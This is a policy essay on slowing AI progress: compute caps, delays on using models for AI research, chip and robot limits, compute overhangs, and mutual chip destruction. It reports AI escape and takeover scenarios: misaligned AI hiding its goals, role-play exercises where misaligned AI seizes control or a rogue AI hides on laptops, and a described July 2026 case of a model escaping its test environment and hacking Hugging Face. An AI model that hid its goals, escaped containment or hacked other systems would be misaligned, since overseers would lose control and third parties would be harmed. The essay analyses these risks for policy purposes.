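Both rules would lose their effect if companies kept adding chips. The AI Futures Project assumes that spillovers from safety research are worth another 5% of computing, so the stricter rule would cut capability research from about 50% of computing to 10%. If total computing kept growing 3.3-fold a year, capability research would be back to its original amount of computing in 16 months. Under Kokotajlo's milder rule, this would take nine months. Serving more customers also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. A limit on research computing would stay effective much longer if combined with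 a limit on chips.

The AI Futures Project also suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only nine months after they finish training it. This would slow a fast feedback loop much more than a slow one. In the simplest case, where AI improves in proportion to the abilities of the models doing the research, the growth rate *g* with the delay satisfies

*g* = *a* × e^(−0.75*g*)

where *a* is the rate without it. If *a* is 0.3 a year, the delay reduces growth to 0.25. If *a* is 3, growth falls to 1.2. People who doubt that a software explosion is possible would therefore give up little by agreeing to the rule. Auditors would need to recognise AI research when they saw a model doing it, which the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do.

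Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) recommends a hard cap on each company's research computing and a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap. As with robots, the cap suits sudden dangers and the tax suits gradual disruption. Calero adds a limit on single training runs as a backstop, because a huge run is harder to pass off as customer service than thousands of small experiments. By one estimate for one company, final training runs use only about 10% of research computing, so limiting them alone would miss most work on algorithms.

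Calero prefers these measures to data-centre moratoriums because a moratorium restricts the use of AI as much as research on it. Under a moratorium, the economy would benefit less from weaker AI systems, and institutions would have less chance to get used to them. It would also hold back specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Calero expects limits on chip plants to do overwhelming collateral damage.

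These are good reasons if the danger comes from AI research, but Calero's measures would leave firms free to build robots and power stations. A company could also evade the measures by splitting itself in two or relabeling research as customer service. Because only the leaders would reach the cap, other companies could catch up with them.

### The overhang objection

Limiting one input to AI while others keep growing creates an *overhang*, potential progress that builds up and is released all at once when the limit ends. Tom Davidson raises this objection to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The plan holds back progress on algorithms from about 2030 but lets computing grow roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson compares this to a city that halts a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures of dry wood.

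The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The table applies this rule to an explosion that would have taken a year with the computing power available at the start of the agreement. The first row uses Davidson's figures, and the others assume slower growth in computing power.

| Growth in computing under the agreement | Length of the explosion if the agreement fails after 3 years | After 10 years |
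|---|---|---|
| As in Plan A | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| Doubling every year | 12 weeks | 3 days |
| 30% a year | 7 months | 8 weeks |
| None | 1 year | 1 year |

Unused algorithms would pile up as well. Companies could study new methods but would need permission to use them, so a company that cheated could apply all the forbidden ones at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion. Each might fear that another would reach superintelligence within a week, and be tempted to go first.

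How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a plan. If an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction were 10%, and a shortage of computing would have prevented a software explosion, Plan A's buildup of computing could cause the explosion its designers want to avoid.

The shortest times in the table are hard to believe. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that if researchers have to wait a week for a result, more chips will not shorten the wait. If such waiting took up just 5% of the original year, the explosion would last about 32 days after three years of Plan A and 19 days after ten, which would still leave governments very little time to react.

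### Destroying each other's chips

Plan A's answer is *mutually assured compute destruction*. If the agreement broke down, each side could destroy the other's new chips, leaving both with roughly the computing power they had before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an earlier version of this idea, in which states deter any rival's bid for AI dominance much as nuclear powers deter attacks.

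Kokotajlo described two methods to 80,000 Hours and would use both. American chips could stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and vice versa. The United States could also put its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China could put its own in a country such as Canada. Each country could then seize the other's data centres with less risk of a world war than if it had to fire missiles at the other's home territory.

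Davidson doubts that this would work quickly enough. If detection or destruction took days, a cheat could finish an explosion, copy its best models elsewhere or send troops to guard its data centres. Enforcement would be even harder with more than two leading powers. If Europe's data centres were within reach of China but not the United States, the US would have to trust China to destroy them.

He worries most that nobody would carry out the threat to attack a country that cheats. Fear of retaliation stops a nuclear power from attacking, but here it would protect the cheat. If the United States cheated, China might spare American data centres to save its own. China would also have to destroy American chip plants and robots, since the robots could soon rebuild everything else, and it would expect to lose its own in return. By then these might make up most of the physical economy.

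It would also leave China relatively weaker. In the 2040 scenario, China has 20% of the world's computing and the United States 35%. China has 8% of the older computing that countries would keep in storage, and the United States has 80%.

Kokotajlo replies that the cost is meant to be enormous, so that no government makes the threat in a quarrel over tariffs. He argues that if other countries let the United States build superintelligence, they must think it will probably turn out well, and they will have had years to study the risks. Public research logs would also let rivals notice dangerous work very quickly.

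This is a fair defence of Plan A against the present race, but it does not fully answer Davidson. A government could see the danger clearly and still refuse to wreck its own economy. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

### Should chips or algorithms wait?

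Davidson leans towards the opposite approach of stopping the growth of computing first and letting algorithms advance slowly. If that went badly, governments could allow more chips later, whereas people would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. And if the agreement failed, anyone who broke it would need time to build more chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks that heavy restrictions on the supply of computing could often gain 15 to 30 years on their own.

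Kokotajlo calls Davidson's alternative "very reasonable" but prefers more chips for several reasons. One is that governments can destroy chips but can't undo the invention of an algorithm. New kinds of AI also seem more likely than larger versions of today's AI to break existing safety methods. Finally, more chips would help if a safe design needed ten times as much computing, for instance because the AI writes out its reasoning in words that people can follow. Davidson accepts that this last advantage is big, and that secret projects could copy better algorithms.

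The overhang objection mostly supports a cap on reinvestment, because fewer chips, chip plants and robots would leave a cheat with less to work with. But a general cap might hardly affect chips, which on Binder's figures are a very small part of an automated economy. Owners could keep within the cap and still build all the chips they wanted, so chips would need their own limit. That limit would have to be much stricter than Plan A's fourfold growth a year, which would mean 64 times as much computing after three years.

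A cap on robots and factories alone would create a different overhang. Robot designs and the AI that controls them would keep improving while the number of robots stayed low, so robots would multiply faster after the cap ended than they could have before it. This seems less dangerous than an overhang of chips, because new factories take months to build and a large build-out would be easy to see.

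Overhangs can also shrink. Calero notes that chipmakers improve by producing in large numbers, so a long slowdown that reduced demand for chips would also make chips improve more slowly.

One commenter on Davidson's post does not think an intelligence explosion is close, because today's AI learns difficult new skills too slowly. But sales of today's AI pay for an enormous stock of chips, which would be available to anyone who found a better method. If that is right, there is a case for limiting chips even if AI companies are far from a software explosion.

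### Time for safety work

Kokotajlo makes the best case for gaining time. A *misaligned* AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, could hide those goals until people could no longer stop it. Tests might therefore miss the most serious faults, and developers might have to halt and start again several times. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone, but a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers who think 100 times as fast as people.

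A limit on chips would gain much of this time only if experiments are the bottleneck, and a limit on robots would barely slow AI research in its early stages.

The extra time could also go to waste. The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing exercises in which the United States and China have agreed in principle to something like Plan A. In one, governments kept cutting the computing power available for AI development but could not see how companies used what was left. Few researchers could work with advanced AI, so safety research made little progress in several years. Then a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening about twice.

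Such exercises mainly show what the players find plausible, but the warning also applies to a reinvestment cap, which would be just as blunt. A long slowdown that held AI at one level for years would achieve much more if researchers kept making progress on safety with that generation of AI than if they learned mainly from each new one.

### Fewer robots for a hostile AI

Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement gives the best argument for keeping robots scarce. Suppose someone under Plan A secretly built an AI that was smarter than all the others. It could use data centres, robots and drones that already existed. Without them, it would first have to build an industry, which other countries would probably notice and bomb.

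Three or four of the AI Futures Project's roughly 100 exercises ended with a rogue AI moving between groups of laptops to hide from the police. It had very little computing power and needed people to help and protect it. Having many robots to take over might make a decisive difference to an AI in that position.

But AI can do serious harm without robots. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, using only software. A hostile AI could also pay people to do physical work or deceive them into doing it. A cap as loose as Plan A's would offer little protection in any case, because it would still allow a huge number of robots.

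Scarcity would matter less if security tests showed that even very capable AI could not take control of other people's robots, and more if robots became common in armies and power stations before anyone had run such tests.

### What delay would cost

*Introducing Plan A* supports a slowdown, but it also calls preventing technological progress one of the worst bets in history. It points out that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI could help prevent remain during a delay. Delay makes sense as long as each extra year lowers the risk from AI by more than the risk of these other disasters in that year.

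For example, suppose AI would bring a 40% risk of catastrophe if developers went ahead now, and every five years of safety work halved that risk. It would be worth waiting about 24 years if the other disasters had a 0.2% chance of happening each year, or about 12 years if they had a 1% chance. These inputs are invented, but the essay also concludes that the right delay is decades rather than centuries. If safety research stopped lowering the risk, there would be no reason to keep waiting.

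The example leaves out everyone who would be poorer or die sooner because of the delay. A cap on factories and robots would mainly delay cheap housing, energy and manufactured goods. It would delay medical research less, since much of that depends on thinking and on fairly small laboratories. A limit on AI research could delay medical discoveries more than goods.

### Who would control the permits?

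In an 80,000 Hours interview, Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo whether a president who wanted to be a dictator could abuse the powers that Plan A gives governments. He answered that an intelligence explosion is the greater danger, because it could turn a company's six-month lead into overwhelming power. Plan A would prevent such explosions, and making research public would also expose any AI that secretly served its makers.

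This is the best defence of a slowdown against the charge that it concentrates power, but it depends on slowing AI research and opening it to the public. A cap on factories would do neither, and officials could still refuse permits to their opponents. Even in one of the exercises based on Plan A, the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi, although developers succeeded in aligning AI.

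Clear rules would leave less room for abuse. The AI Futures Project notes that a fixed limit on research computing applies equally to every leading company, which makes favouritism easier to spot. A rule based on officials' judgement of each company's risk would make it easier to punish a company the government disliked. By the same reasoning, auctioning robot permits under a published formula would be safer than approving factories one at a time. Kokotajlo also suggests that a congressional committee or a body like the Supreme Court could oversee the president's decisions.

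A slowdown would also shift power between countries. Davidson fears that Plan A would let China nearly catch up in chips and algorithms, and that China's industrial strength would then help it win if the agreement collapsed and the race resumed. A limit on chips alone would not reduce that industrial advantage, but a strict cap on factories and robots would. Such a cap might reassure the US government but would be harder for the Chinese government to accept.

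According to Calero, a government that already has these powers may use them when something else would work better, but one that waits to create them may not be ready in time. A small trial could help with both problems. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with a rule that companies spend 5 to 20% of their computing on safety research. That would show whether auditors can enforce a simple rule fairly before a government gives them any say over who may build a factory.
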